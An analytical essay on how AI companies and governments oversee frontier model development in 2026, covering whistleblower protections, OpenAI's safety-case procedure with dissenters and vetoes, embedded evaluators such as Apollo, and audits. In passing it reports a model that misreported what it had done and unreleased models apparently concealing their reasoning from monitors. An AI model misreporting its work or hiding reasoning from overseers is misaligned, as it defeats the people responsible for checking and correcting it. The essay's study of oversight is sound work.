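Resignations can attract attention. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused them in September of gambling with people's lives, and his post spread widely. A few days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to slow down, though he gave the Hugging Face attack as a reason. But an employee can resign in protest only once, and the company then loses someone who was willing to object. If the people most likely to object are also the most likely to leave, each departure weakens the company's internal checks.

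Public letters, such as "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, let people speak together, which makes it harder to single anyone out, but they are not binding. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed a letter asking developers to pause training powerful systems for at least six months. No such pause followed, and Elon Musk, one of the signatories, founded an AI company that year.

An employee with evidence of a specific danger may want to take it to the authorities without losing her job. California's Act protects staff who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about either of two things:

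- a violation of the Act
- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, which means, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report internally, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about it.

The protection is narrow. A tester who thought GPT-6.1 Astra too deceptive to release might struggle to show a danger on that scale. An engineer outside the safety teams who noticed something odd, as Freund did with xz, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. The Act also does not cover disclosures to journalists.

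European law covers more people, including contractors and job applicants. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and in limited circumstances, such as imminent danger, it protects people who go public. But a worker still needs a breach to report, and the EU has postponed many of the Act's duties. A US federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would protect people who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. That would better fit what an insider is likely to know, because many dangerous decisions about AI are legal.

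### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, sets out a more formal approach. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

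A safety case is harder to make for a model in training. Safety cases normally concern a system's deployment in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A model in training is still changing, so the argument has to cover what it might become before the next check. Anthropic has conceded that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible, and suggested aiming instead for a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

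Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The safety case must cover the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, as well as its containment and the monitoring of the run. It then goes through several steps:

1. A member of another team writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and giving an independent estimate of the risk.
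2. The training team answers the dissent.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within the time limit during training, the run pauses automatically.
5. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts its plan for pausing every affected run.

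Assigning someone to dissent is the best part of the design, because an employee whose job is to criticise a plan needs much less courage than one who interrupts a meeting to do it. The scrub nurse who stopped the heart operation had to refuse to work, whereas OpenAI's dissenter would be doing what her manager asked.

The vetoes let people block a launch but not force one, like the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Three vetoes add little protection if everyone relies on the same information, as with the Soviet command centres above Petrov, and these leaders may also want the same launch. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that they do not all sit at one level of management. He also wants an attempted breach to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He doubts that the whole list would be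 enough for much more capable systems.

OpenAI has begun to build some binding procedure into its systems. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, its central system for stopping models now requires an approved safety case for every agentic task and blocks requests if the system itself fails. Managers must still judge whether a safety case deserves approval, and only OpenAI can hold them to the procedure.

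### Evaluators, auditors and the White House

One way to check those managers is to have outsiders work inside their companies. In September Amodei proposed an independent evaluator inside each frontier company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

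Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. They will have access to unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers who can explain them. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any cuts affect its conclusions.

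Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. The terms especially affect staff who want to raise a concern, because Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

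The White House accord of 29 September applies a similar idea to six companies. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists four commitments: internal controls on models, a team to oversee them, an independent external assessment, and a board committee that receives the findings. The commitments are voluntary, and the accord leaves open whether Congress or the states should turn them into law.

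Illinois SB 315 provides for statutory audits of AI developers. A company cannot end this legal duty, as it could a pilot scheme, when a contract runs out or an auditor becomes inconvenient.

| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI's managers and board | Whether the evidence justifies continuing |
| Embedded evaluators | OpenAI and the evaluators, under their agreements | What to test, and how much the redactions hide |
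| Audits under Illinois SB 315 | The state, once the duty applies | Whether the company's evidence supports its claims |
| White House accord | Nobody, although a company that broke it might be embarrassed | Almost everything, including which controls are good enough |

At the end of September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its guardrails. In his motion, he cited the companies' own requests for regulation, claiming that they had asked the government "to tie them to the mast". A judge could enforce such an order, but would have to decide which guardrails were adequate while knowing far less about the technology than the people who built the model.

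### Dangers that nobody wrote down

People who favour good judgement over binding procedure can cite an incident from earlier in the summer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures "not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations". The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. A procedure based only on the existing tests would not have required the pause.

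GPT-6.1 Astra supports the same point, because a capability threshold would not have caught a model that misreported what it had done. Conscientious insiders may also be the only people able to notice such behaviour, because nobody else uses the newest models. In late November, Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relayed reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether some unreleased models could be released safely. Some of those models had apparently shown signs of concealing their reasoning from the people monitoring them.

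This is a good argument for letting insiders stop things, but a weaker one for counting on them to do so, because they have a lot to lose. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the press exposed them and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. But OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing in August to sell shares to the public, so an employee who delays a launch may still reduce the value of her own savings and her colleagues'.

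Secrecy makes it hard for her to find out whether she is right. She may see one worrying transcript but not the results of another team's tests, and confidentiality rules can stop her from asking an outside expert. OpenAI's guidelines would help by letting staff request the original records during an investigation of a serious incident. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers the week Robinson resigned. A colleague deciding whether to object would probably have noticed the firings, whatever the reasons for them.

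Competition puts pressure on the managers whom an employee with safety concerns has to persuade. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from 1 December, OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. It proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model.

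Agreeing on such thresholds could violate antitrust law. Amodei has said that companies might need a narrow waiver before they coordinate, and a lawsuit already accuses four of them of conspiring to slow the improvement of their products. The White House accord provides for regular meetings on safety standards, which might serve as that waiver. OpenAI's proposal leaves open where the first threshold would lie and what a developer would have to do to pass.
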